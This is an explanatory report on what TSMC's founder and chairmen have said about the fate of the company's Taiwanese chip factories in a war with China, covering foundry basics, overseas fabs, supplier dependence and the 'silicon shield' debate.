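# What TSMC's leaders have said about their chip factories in a war over Taiwan

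## TSMC, its three leaders and where its chips are made

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It makes most of the advanced processors that artificial intelligence runs on, mainly in Taiwan. Since 2021, interviewers, reporters and shareholders have asked founder Morris Chang, former chairman Mark Liu and current chairman C.C. Wei what a war would do to the factories.

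A war over Taiwan would be with China, which regards the island as part of its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan, which has its own elected government and armed forces.

### What a foundry does

A foundry manufactures chips that other firms design. Nvidia, Apple and AMD own no fabs, the plants where chips are made, so they send their designs to TSMC, which makes the chips for them. When Chang founded TSMC in 1987, most chip firms made their own products, and a company that only manufactured for others was a novelty. It appealed to customers because it would never compete with them. In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers.

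Inside a fab, machines build up circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. They coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat the cycle, for hundreds of steps in all. The full sequence is called a "process", and each generation has a label such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation, with smaller transistors packed more closely together, but it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. "Leading edge" means the newest generations in volume production, currently 3 and 2 nanometres.

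AI chips need these processes because they do an enormous amount of arithmetic and data centres have limited electricity. On its July 2026 results call, TSMC gave figures for its next generation, A14, due in volume production in 2028 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Compared with the 2-nanometre process, A14 should run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. With that power saving, the same electricity would support at least a third more computation, even without improvements to the chip's design.

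An AI chip needs advanced packaging as well as a good process. The processor constantly fetches data from memory, and if the memory sits far away on a circuit board, the processor spends much of its time waiting. A lithography machine can also print only a limited area in one exposure, so a very big processor has to consist of several pieces. CoWoS, the type of advanced packaging TSMC uses most, deals with both problems by placing the processor pieces and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring, so that the assembly behaves like one chip.

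On the October 2026 results call, Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing these packages at five times the size of a single exposure and developing versions nine and fourteen times the size, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account and transcript (张, 2026). Finished wafers are of little use to an AI company if nobody can package them, and in July Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He said he would welcome it if competitors took on some of the work.

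Customers can't easily take their designs elsewhere, because they develop each one around a particular process. Wei, repeating a line from one of his customers, said in July that choosing a chip technology is not like buying milk from 7-Eleven. He said it takes about five years to learn a process, test it, prepare capacity and reach high volume.

### The speakers and their interests

Chang had retired before he made the remarks discussed here, so he spoke as TSMC's founder and not as one of its officers. Mark Liu was chairman from 2018 until 4 June 2024, when the board unanimously elected Wei chairman and chief executive (TSMC, 2024). Liu and Wei spoke for the company when they answered questions in office.

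Chang had more room to be blunt than a serving chairman, who can move the share price, frighten customers and annoy at least one government by talking publicly about the destruction of his fabs.

TSMC's most important customers are American. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that his AI customers are in the United States and ask for a lot of support from the fabs there. They want to hear that supply is safe and that more of it will come from nearby. Investors want the same assurance about their money, and sometimes ask for it directly. At the shareholders' meeting in June 2026, Wei assured them that the company's fab in Nanjing, in mainland China, had strong support from local authorities and faced no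 asset risk, according to Howard Liu's *‘Not afraid’* (2026) in the South China Morning Post. The assurance may well be right, but it is weak evidence, because the chairman of a company with a plant in Nanjing could hardly give any other answer in public.

Taiwan's government has a more direct hold on the company. Its National Development Fund had a representative among the ten directors whom shareholders elected in 2024. Wei said in June 2026 that when TSMC plans a new investment abroad, it consults the government and announces the investment only after winning approval, according to CNA's *台積電再加碼投資美國* (2026). TSMC also relies on the state for water, power and land. Later that month, Wei spoke at a ceremony for a new science park in southern Taiwan, with President Lai Ching-te present. He said that he had recently wondered whether the company would need water trucks, and that Lai had told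 him of plans to link the island's reservoirs. He added that for semiconductors "Taiwan will definitely be the most important place", according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026).

Washington can use tariffs as a bargaining tool. In January 2026 Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, noted foreign press reports of a deal in which the basic US tariff on Taiwanese goods would fall from 20 to 15 percent and TSMC would expand its American capacity. Six months later the company pledged another $100 billion to Arizona. The US government and TSMC explained the pledge differently, each in a way that suited its own interests, though both explanations can be true. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), presented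 it as a result of the trade deal. Wei, announcing the pledge the same day, spoke mostly of demand from his American customers, though he also thanked the US authorities for their support.

Wei tells one audience that TSMC is speeding up in Arizona and another that Taiwan will remain its main base. These statements can both be true, and he chooses which to stress. The commitments that he and his predecessors have made are a better guide to where production is going than what he stresses to a given audience.

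### Where the fabs are

TSMC's main fabs, operating or under construction, are in five places. It also runs older fabs in Shanghai and Washington state, which make chips far behind the leading edge. The table draws on TSMC's October and January calls and its annual report for 2025.

| Place | Processes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2 and 3 nanometres, plus older processes | 2 nanometres in volume production at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung since late 2025; new 3-nanometre fabs at Tainan due to start in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028 |
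| Arizona | 4 nanometres in the first fab, 3 in the second, 2 and below in later ones | First fab in volume production since late 2024; second fab complete, with tools going in and production due in the third quarter of 2027; third fab under construction; fourth fab and first packaging plant at the permit stage in January 2026 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Older processes in the first fab, 3 nanometres in the second | First fab in volume production since late 2024; second due in 2028 |
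| Dresden, Germany | 28/22 and 16/12 nanometres | Under construction since 2024 |
| Nanjing, China | 16 nanometres | Operating |

TSMC's Dresden fab will supply car makers and industry with chips made using processes many generations behind the leading edge. The first Kumamoto fab does similar work, including chips for image sensors. Neither could replace Taiwan as a source of AI processors. The foreign sites relevant to AI are Arizona and the second Kumamoto fab, and of those two, only Arizona is producing chips so far.

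These dates mean that every 2- and 3-nanometre wafer TSMC now makes in volume comes from Taiwan. Those two generations accounted for 41 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The 5-nanometre generation, which includes Arizona's 4-nanometre process, accounted for another 28 percent, and most of its fabs are also in Taiwan. Packaging is at least as concentrated in Taiwan. At the start of 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build its first advanced packaging plant in the United States, so American wafers that needed TSMC's advanced packaging had to be sent abroad.

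In January 2026 Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, restated the company's plan to have about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below in Arizona once the cluster of fabs there is complete. This is the most recent percentage from TSMC itself. The company has no plans for 2-nanometre production in Japan or Germany, so the other 70 percent or so would be in Taiwan. When an analyst asked when Arizona would reach its share, Wei gave no date.

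The July pledge came after that target and may have raised it, since the money is for fabs at 2 nanometres and below and for packaging. But in October Wei said that TSMC would build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Roughly seven in ten of the new plants would therefore be in Taiwan, close to the split in the older target. The comparison is rough, because plants differ a good deal in size and some will package chips rather than make them.

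### The American commitment

TSMC's announced investment in Arizona has grown more than twentyfold in six years. The company announced its first fab there in 2020, at a cost of $12 billion. In December 2022 it added a second and put the cost of both at about $40 billion, saying they would eventually produce more than 600,000 wafers a year. A third fab raised the total to $65 billion. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, bringing the total to $165 billion. A further $100 billion in July 2026 brought it to $265 billion and, by the Commerce Department's count, 12 fabs and packaging plants.

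These are pledges, and their dates have changed. In 2022 TSMC expected the second Arizona fab to start production in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028, and Focus Taiwan reported that Wei then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American clients had urged the company to hurry. The newest $100 billion has no public schedule. Wei said in July that the company had a plan but that the timing would depend on the market and on customers. TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is a record $60 to $64 billion. At that rate, the Arizona total would equal more than four years of the company's capital spending.

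TSMC may also make chips at American sites outside Arizona. In October Wei confirmed that the company had sent a team to assess Texas and was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-plant project. He said any such arrangement would require TSMC to run the fab.

### What Taipei wants to keep

On the day of the July announcement, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). This is consistent with TSMC's plan to build fabs in Arizona for processes of 2 nanometres and below, provided that Taiwan has a newer process by the time each one goes abroad.

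TSMC was ramping up its 3-nanometre process in Taiwan in 2023 and expects to start using it in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, about four years later. By then, the Taiwanese fabs will have been producing 2-nanometre chips for well over a year, and the A14 process will be close to volume production.

The gap could narrow, because TSMC is trying to build faster in Arizona and its customers there want the newest process as soon as it exists. But for now, a policy of keeping the best technology at home requires little of TSMC beyond what it already does. Wei said in January that most of the new capacity was going into Taiwan because the company could make the quickest progress there.

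## Could captured fabs still make chips?

Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, so a successful invasion would leave China holding them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN's Fareed Zakaria that the fabs would not work if captured. The interview was broadcast on 31 July 2022, as Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was starting an Asian tour. Beijing had threatened a forceful response if she stopped in Taiwan.

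Zakaria asked whether Taiwan's place in China's supply chain put the island in danger or protected it. He suggested that Beijing might decide it needed "total control" of such a valuable asset. Liu answered, "Nobody can control TSMC by force." He said an invasion would make the factory "non-operable" because it relies on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis. This wording comes from the rush transcript of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022), which has "correction" where Liu almost certainly said "connection". Most of the press printed "not operable", as in bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*.

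Liu's conclusion follows from a fab's need for constant foreign help only if that help would stop after a seizure and the captor couldn't replace it. Liu stated neither condition, though he presumably assumed both. The need for help is easy to document. Whether foreign firms would withdraw it is a political question that depends a lot on how China gained control of the fabs.

### What a fab needs from abroad

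Hunter (2023), in *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions*, reported Liu's point together with the view of Chris Miller, who wrote the industry history *Chip War*. Miller agreed that every fab in Taiwan needs regular deliveries of foreign parts, gases and chemicals, and thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to keep the fabs running without these and foreign maintenance. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, add to this list design software, mostly from American firms, and light-sensitive coatings called photoresists, from Japan. They argue that no single country can carry out every step of chipmaking.

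Lithography is one example of this dependence. The finest patterns on leading-edge chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. An EUV machine produces its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to keep cleaning and replacing parts. ASML itself depends on two German firms, TRUMPF for the light source and Zeiss for the optics, according to Pham and Scholten's article in War on the Rocks. Each machine costs over €200 million and would stop working without a large team of technicians, according to Evertiq's *ASML*.

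ASML earned €2.762 billion from maintaining and upgrading machines in the second quarter of 2026, nearly 30 percent of its revenue, according to TrendForce. Some of that money pays for upgrades a fab could do without, so the figure overstates the cost of just keeping the machines running.

A captor would have to replace other suppliers besides ASML. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* cites *Chip War* on three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit extremely thin layers of material on the wafer and find defects a few nanometres across.

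Output would probably fall before many machines broke down. Machines drift out of adjustment, and the toolmakers' engineers help find and correct the errors, which is roughly what Liu meant by software diagnosis. Small errors matter because they compound across steps. If a process has 500 steps and each leaves 99.9 percent of the chips undamaged, about 61 percent of the chips come out good. If each step leaves 99.5 percent undamaged, only about 8 percent do, even though every machine is still running.

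Liu didn't say how soon the fabs would stop, and no leading-edge fab has lost all its suppliers before. A power cut would stop production immediately and ruin some of the wafers in the machines. Gases and chemicals would last as long as the stocks on site. Spare parts would run out at different times, and a captor could strip some machines to keep others running. Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reports that Taiwan's economics ministry and outside experts have said cut supplies and unstable power would paralyse the fabs within a short time, even without physical damage. If the power stayed on, a reasonable guess is that leading-edge output would collapse over weeks or a few months.

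### Would the suppliers stop?

Most people who repeat Liu's argument take for granted that the suppliers would leave, but a second article from the Council on Foreign Relations makes the assumption explicit. It says that China could not operate the fabs without American and allied support, which Washington would "presumably" refuse.

Morris Chang made the same condition explicit a year after Liu's interview. "We control all the choke points," he told the New York Times, adding that China "can't really do anything if we want to choke them". *The Chip Titan Whose Life's Work Is at the Center* (Mozur and Liu, 2023) explains that "we" meant the United States and its chip-making allies: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The passage is about China's expensive attempt to build its own chip industry, not about captured fabs, but the remark mostly applies to them too. China would gain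 Taiwan's choke point by taking the island, but the other countries would still control theirs and could choose whether to use them.

TSMC's history suggests that suppliers would obey an American order. In 2020 TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer, because American rules required it to. Mark Liu told the New York Times that the company relied on American technology and had no say (Liu and Mozur, 2023, *Why TSMC Will Keep Its Roots in Taiwan*).

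Allied governments have been slower to agree, and in peacetime they still argue over a complete cut-off. In August 2026 Washington was still preparing to press the Netherlands for a near-total ban on ASML's equipment sales to China, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, could extend the restrictions to servicing machines that China already has, and the Netherlands could face sanctions if it refused.

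An invasion would settle much of that argument. Foreign engineers would leave or refuse to come, insurers would keep ships away, and a government that let its companies service the captured fabs would be helping an invader. Liu's unstated condition is therefore a fairly safe assumption for an invasion, which is what he was asked about.

### Destroyed, disconnected or blockaded

Chang gave a blunter answer in October 2022, when Lesley Stahl of *60 Minutes* asked him what would happen if China's priority was to come and nationalise TSMC. "If there's a war, I mean, it would be destroyed. Everything will be destroyed," he said, according to CBS News' *The persistent threat of China invading Taiwan*.

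Chang's prediction differs from Liu's argument, though press reports often conflate them. Liu argued that the fabs could survive undamaged and still be useless, because nobody would supply or service them. Chang predicted that they would be physically destroyed. He didn't say who would destroy them, or whether he meant bombing, sabotage or general fighting, so his prediction is hard to test. It is plausible, since a fab needs clean air, steady power and very little vibration, and a nearby battle could disrupt all three conditions.

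Either way, no chips would come out at first. The difference is in how production could recover, and a blockade makes a third case.

| Condition of the fabs | Why production stops | What a restart would take |
|---|---|---|
| Blockaded | TSMC still runs them, but fuel, materials and parts can't get in | Open sea and air routes, then work to bring idle machines back into adjustment |
| Disconnected | A captor holds intact fabs without foreign parts, service or enough willing staff | A settlement that brings suppliers and engineers back |
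| Destroyed | The buildings and machines are wrecked | New fabs and new machines |

Rebuilding would take years. In October 2026 a veteran analyst said Musk's Terafab would need five to ten years to materialise (Focus Taiwan, *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC*, 2026). TSMC, which is more experienced than a newcomer, took about four years to get its first Arizona fab from announcement to volume production, but its Taiwanese fabs were intact and it could send engineers from them. After a war that ruined those fabs, it would also be competing with every other chipmaker for ASML's machines.

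A disconnected fab could resume production much sooner if the politics allowed it. The machines would need repair and adjustment after standing idle, and some of the staff might have left permanently, but nobody would have to construct a new building.

TSMC's leaders have said little in public about recovery. They tend to say that chips would not be the main concern in a war. Earlier in the CNN interview, when Zakaria asked what an invasion would do to Taiwan and its economy, Liu said that "the chip is not the most important thing we should worry about". He was more concerned about the collapse of the international order and the right of people in Taiwan to choose their way of life. On 4 June 2024, the day he became chairman, Wei told reporters that if war came, there would be far greater concerns than the semiconductor industry, according to Taiwan News. Chang had already made a similar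 remark in 2022 on the Brookings podcast *Vying for Talent*.

This view of what matters is hard to fault, since Taiwan has more than 23 million people and a war could kill a great many of them. But it doesn't help a customer who wants to know when deliveries would resume. It also lets a serving chairman avoid describing the loss of his own factories.

### Blockade, surrender and older chips

Liu's argument is strongest for a violent seizure of leading-edge fabs. China could get chips out of Taiwan, or stop others from getting them, in other ways.

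In a blockade nobody captures the fabs, so his claim about control by force doesn't apply, but the dependence he described still does. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and the fabs also rely on imported parts and chemicals. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. The economics ministry dismissed the concern and said the chip supply chain was resilient (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). The ministry has a strong incentive to reassure customers, so its confidence is weak evidence. Hunter cites an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that a blockade alone would cost the world economy $2 trillion.

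China could also run a blockade that spared the fabs. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) presents a scenario set in 2027 in which the Chinese military holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan and requires ships and aircraft to submit to inspection. Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments, and the coal and gas for the fabs' power stations, will get through. The rest of the economy suffers, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state-backed buyers then bid for 51 percent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's sea and air traffic if Taipei accepts.

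Collins and Erickson call this unlikely but very damaging if it happened. Liu's argument wouldn't apply, because nobody would have stormed a fab and the supplies would never have stopped. Washington could order toolmakers to cut TSMC off, but that would also cut off American companies' source of chips. Collins and Erickson think it very plausible that American allies, and powerful interests within the United States, would refuse to go along. They point out that US policymakers were reluctant to restrict Russian oil exports severely because they feared the cost at home, and TSMC matters more to American business than Russian oil did. AI companies have become much more dependent on TSMC since 2023, so the objection to a cutoff is stronger now.

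China would still need the staff. Collins and Erickson doubt that it could compel good work from them, since engineers could refuse to serve a Chinese-controlled company, quietly sabotage equipment or stop taking the extra care that keeps a fab productive. Many executives are American citizens or have children who are. Staff resistance would be a real obstacle, but people who would resist an invader might cooperate after a negotiated surrender if they had families to support and still had their old jobs.

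In August 2026 a Beijing social-media account that covers Taiwan proposed guarantees for TSMC after unification, yam News reported. The company would keep its managerial independence and gain closer access to the mainland market, and ordinary Taiwanese would share in the benefits. A social-media account can't bind the Chinese government, and many Taiwanese would remember what happened to Beijing's promises to Hong Kong. Still, the proposal is for a working company with its staff in place, the outcome a military seizure would be least likely to produce.

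Liu's argument is weaker for older chips. Fabs print less demanding patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. China can't buy EUV machines, but it has bought some DUV machines. Chinese fabs use them for older processes and some advanced ones, according to TrendForce, so Chinese engineers know the equipment. If they took over TSMC's older fabs, they could bring parts from the mainland, replace some foreign tools with Chinese ones, and coerce or hire enough local staff to restart some production. Yields would probably be poor at first, and a new ban could make the DUV machines harder to keep running. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would stop exports of all advanced DUV machines to China and restrict servicing there, according to van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*.

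"Non-operable" is too strong a word for the older fabs, but it looks about right for the 2- and 3-nanometre fabs, which need EUV and matter most for AI compute. A captor who got only the older lines working would gain useful chips for cars, appliances and weapons but would still lack the best AI processors.

### Seize, destroy or disable

Chen Wenling, a prominent economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group overseen by China's top economic planning agency, said in a 2022 speech that "we must seize TSMC". Taipei Times (2022) reported that she wanted China to do this if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Such sanctions would make the fabs especially hard to run, because the countries imposing them supply the machines. Her remark shows that the idea had some support among people close to the Chinese government, but not that any of them had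 worked out how to operate the plants.

American strategists had already proposed ensuring that captured fabs could not make chips. In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's quarterly, McKinney and Harris argued that Taiwan and the United States should threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. They suggested making the destruction automatic, so that Beijing would believe the threat, and planning to evacuate the engineers. Their precedent was Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron-ore mines to deter Nazi Germany. The proposal was never US policy, and McKinney later described its purpose as reducing the risk of war in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024).

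If Liu is right, blowing up the fabs would add little to the immediate loss, because China would lose its supply of TSMC's leading-edge chips as soon as the suppliers left. Destroying the fabs would make the loss permanent, which would also hurt Taiwan and every TSMC customer.

Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war* reports that Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that TSMC couldn't keep operating without components and equipment such as ASML's. China therefore couldn't make chips there even if it captured the "golden hen", he argued. The legislators had asked him about a report that Washington was considering evacuating TSMC's engineers if China invaded, so he had an obvious reason to reassure them. His argument is essentially the one Liu made ten weeks earlier, so it hardly counts as independent support.

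The Council on Foreign Relations critique reaches the same conclusion and adds two political objections. China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, so the threat of ruined fabs is unlikely to stop an invasion. Talk of blowing up the industry Taiwan is proudest of also helps Chinese propagandists, who tell Taiwanese people that America sees them as pawns. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, gave them material when he compared destroying the fabs to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940.

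People with different aims have adopted the view that captured fabs would be useless. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls them a "hollow prize" in arguing against an American commitment to fight. Pham and Scholten use the fabs' dependence on suppliers to argue that Washington should put supply chains at the centre of deterrence. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, also expects China to have major difficulties running even fabs seized intact. Their agreement gives the view some support, but they all reason from much the same list of suppliers, and none of them has been able to test the conclusion on a captured fab.

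Toolmakers may have a quicker way to stop captured fabs than waiting for parts to run out. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invades (Bloomberg Law, *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, 2024). ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely. The Bangkok Post version of the story mentions that the Netherlands had run simulations. Newspapers around the world printed the story, but it all came from Bloomberg's one report, and neither company has publicly explained how the shutdown works.

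A captor could block a remote shutdown by cutting the fabs' outside connections before the command arrived, unless the machines were designed to stop when they lost contact. A software lock that ASML could later remove would leave the fabs disconnected but with some hope of a restart, while one that damaged the machines would be closer to destruction. Either lock would prevent a captor from making chips during the weeks or months that the stocks on site might otherwise last.

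Disabling the machines keeps the chips from China, but no one else gets them either. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) warn that by taking Taiwan, China could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. The chip analyst Claus Aasholm goes further and asks whether China might want the fabs gone, though he says he has no sign that it is planning this. If China did want that, Liu's warning would not deter it.

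## Does the world's need for the fabs prevent a war?

If a war would stop the fabs, everyone who depends on them has a reason to prevent it. The "silicon shield" is the argument that this dependence protects Taiwan, either by deterring China from attacking or by committing other countries to defend the island.

### Two arguments under one name

The journalist Craig Addison, a former editor of an electronics trade magazine, brought the phrase into use in September 2000 with *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000). He pointed out that Taiwan had become the world's third-largest producer of information technology hardware. He meant computers as much as chips, and named Acer and Quanta alongside TSMC. He wrote that an attack would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in America, Japan and Europe. He thought that Jiang Zemin, then China's president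 and once its minister of electronics, must know this.

Addison also argued that America's dependence on Taiwan made it "highly probable" that the United States would fight for the island. He compared this with the Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with Kuwait itself. He also cited 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait before an election and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison took this as a sign that America would not let anyone disrupt Taiwan's exports, though it had plenty of other reasons to send the ships.

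He expanded the article into a book in 2001. Andy Grove of Intel called the idea "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", according to the Taipei Times. President Tsai Ing-wen popularised it in a 2021 article for Foreign Affairs, according to Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan.

Domino Theory separates the argument about China from the argument about the United States, and the two rest on different assumptions. China will hold back for the sake of chips only if it depends on Taiwan for them, can't replace them quickly and expects a war to cut them off. Its leaders must also care more about losing the chips than about what they hope to gain from a war.

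The argument about the United States holds only if Americans need the chips badly enough to fight a nuclear power over them and could defeat an invasion, or at least inflict heavy losses on the invaders. Beijing must also believe that they would try. A war over the fabs would probably shut them down, so a president who joined one after it had begun couldn't save the chip supply. America's need for chips is therefore a stronger reason to threaten war than to carry out the threat.

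### What TSMC's leaders have said about whether war will come

Mark Liu made his best-known remark on the "silicon shield" in May 2021, during a chip shortage that had idled car factories. Lesley Stahl of *60 Minutes* asked him what the phrase meant, and he said that "the world all needs Taiwan's high-tech industry support", so other countries would not let a war happen there. This sounded like an endorsement, and Zafar (2021), on the technology site Wccftech, reported it as Liu's own belief. But when Stahl then asked whether his industry was keeping Taiwan safe, Liu replied, "I cannot comment on the safety." Both answers are in CBS News' *Chip shortage highlights U.S. dependence on fragile supply chain*.

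Liu was less guarded that July, when an investor asked about the threat of invasion on the *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021). He said that everybody wanted peace in the Taiwan Strait, partly because it benefited every country and partly because "no one wants to disrupt" the chip supply chain. He added that Covid alone had caused a major disruption to the world economy, and that he was "optimistic". This is the closest any of the three men has come to predicting that the world's need for the fabs will prevent a war.

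In the July 2022 interview with CNN, Liu claimed only that "people will think twice on this", because a war would suddenly deprive the Chinese of their most advanced components and cause turmoil on both sides. He said China accounted for about 10 percent of TSMC's business, and that it was "not a bad thing" if the Chinese needed the company. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier. Liu called that war a loss for Russia, Ukraine and the West, and hoped that all of them would apply the lesson to Taiwan.

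When Stahl asked Morris Chang about the shield in October 2022, Chang said that because TSMC supplied so much of the world, "maybe somebody will refrain from attacking it". According to Taiwan News, he thought an attacker would refrain if their priority was economic wellbeing. If they had a different priority, he predicted that everything would be destroyed.

By the summer of 2023, Liu had dropped the idea, at least in public, that the world's need for the fabs prevents a war. He told the New York Times that "China will not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors" and "will not NOT invade" because of them. He said it was up to the United States and China to maintain the status quo, "which both sides want". It is doubtful that China wants the status quo, since its stated goal is unification.

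In his public answers about war, C.C. Wei has never said that the world's need for the fabs would prevent one. On the day he became chairman in June 2024, he said that the leaders of both sides and of the world were "clever and wise and will not let a war happen", according to Taiwan News. Two years later, a small shareholder worried about the Nanjing plant asked him to estimate the most TSMC could lose in assets from a force majeure event, meaning one beyond the company's control, which the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, took to mean war. Wei replied, "It won't happen," and said that the matter ended there.

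Most of these statements can be reconciled, with some effort. If chips are one of many reasons for Beijing to avoid a war, Liu could consistently say in 2022 that they would make it hesitate and in 2023 that they wouldn't determine whether it attacked. Chang's condition also fits this view, and he is the only one of the three who said openly that the protection the fabs give Taiwan depends on what the attacker wants.

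Liu's optimism in July 2021 is harder to reconcile with his position in 2023, because he had given the chip supply chain as a reason to expect peace. He may have changed his mind. In between, Russia had accepted heavy economic losses to invade Ukraine, and the United States had cut China off from many advanced chips. But the later position also suited TSMC. If chips don't attract an invasion, customers needn't worry that their orders make Taiwan a target, and if chips don't prevent one, people in Taiwan have no grounds to accuse the company of endangering the island by building in Arizona.

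Wei's 2026 forecast is the most confident of these, and he gave the least reasoning for it. He refused to give a shareholder a figure for war losses, but any figure would have made headlines around the world, so his refusal reveals very little about what he expects.

### Does China hold back for the sake of chips?

The belief that economic cost will restrain China predates TSMC's dominance and concerns much more than chips. In their introduction to papers from a December 2000 US Army War College conference, Scobell and Wortzel listed it as one of two major assumptions behind the argument that China would not use force.

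Most experts now think the chip version of the argument is weak. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that China would invade for national pride, not for TSMC. The Communist Party's claim to the island, which dates from 1949, is also much older than the company. This objection is right about motive, but it doesn't rule out that chips help deter an invasion. China has refrained from invading since 1949, so chips can't explain the first decades of its restraint, though they might have added to it since.

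Export controls are a more specific problem for the argument, because a war can't cut China off from chips that Washington already stops it from buying. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe how American rules have gradually closed off the best AI chips. They quote the head of Huawei's cloud business admitting in 2024 that China faced "limited computing power", and report that the AI company DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked computing power. The Trump administration has relaxed some of the rules, so the cut-off isn't complete.

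China would still lose a great deal, because the controls cover only advanced chips. In 2024, Domino Theory put Taiwan's share of China's chip imports at about 36 percent. China was far from its goal of making 70 percent of its own chips by 2025. A war would also do enormous damage unrelated to chips. A Brookings paper (2026) mentions a possible global toll of tens of trillions of dollars from the fighting and from disruption to trade, investment and financial markets. A Chinese leader willing to accept a good part of that damage would probably not be deterred by losing processors for cars and phones.

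Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also argue that the controls may have given China a reason to attack. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an unbeatable lead in AI, a war that stopped the Taiwanese fabs would hurt America more than China. The incentive would be strongest before the fabs in Arizona could work independently of Taiwan, which they thought unlikely before 2030. They don't predict an attack, and they expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration. They also list several things that might hold Xi Jinping back, including a fragile economy, doubts about his army's readiness and the possibility that he thinks superior AI is hype. But AI has moved quickly since they wrote in August 2025, and if a fear of falling behind matters in Beijing, it probably matters more now.

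The shield also offers little protection against pressure that doesn't interrupt the chip supply, as in Collins and Erickson's takeover scenario, because TSMC's customers would then have much less reason to object.

### Would the United States fight for the fabs?

The AI boom has most strengthened the American half of the argument. In *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, Benard and Feith urged Donald Trump before a summit with Xi not to treat the island as just another item to negotiate, because it is central to the technology AI depends on.

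Critics reply that Washington has older and better reasons than chips to care about Taiwan. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) called the shield a myth, because the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 and the island has been a chip power for two decades at most. Another opinion article, published in the Taipei Times (2025) that October, argued that America would fight to prevent the collapse of the regional order, not for TSMC. It added that whoever controls TSMC also controls the shield, at least for a while, so if China took the company, it might inherit the world's dependence on it. That is a real worry after a negotiated takeover but much less of one after an invasion, because captured leading-edge fabs would not run.

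Chips could still add to America's other motives. Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao (2025) tested this in *Chips and democracy* with two survey experiments on Americans' willingness to support military intervention abroad. They compared how much support depended on whether the country in need of help was a democracy and on whether it made advanced chips. Chip production raised support significantly in the experiment run during a severe global chip shortage, but had a smaller effect in the one run after supply had stabilised. Democracy had a more consistent effect.

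If that result holds, the shield is strongest when voters are short of chips. The 2021 shortage kept people from buying cars. Today's shortage is in AI chips and their packaging, and it mainly affects companies that build data centres, so the public might not respond the same way.

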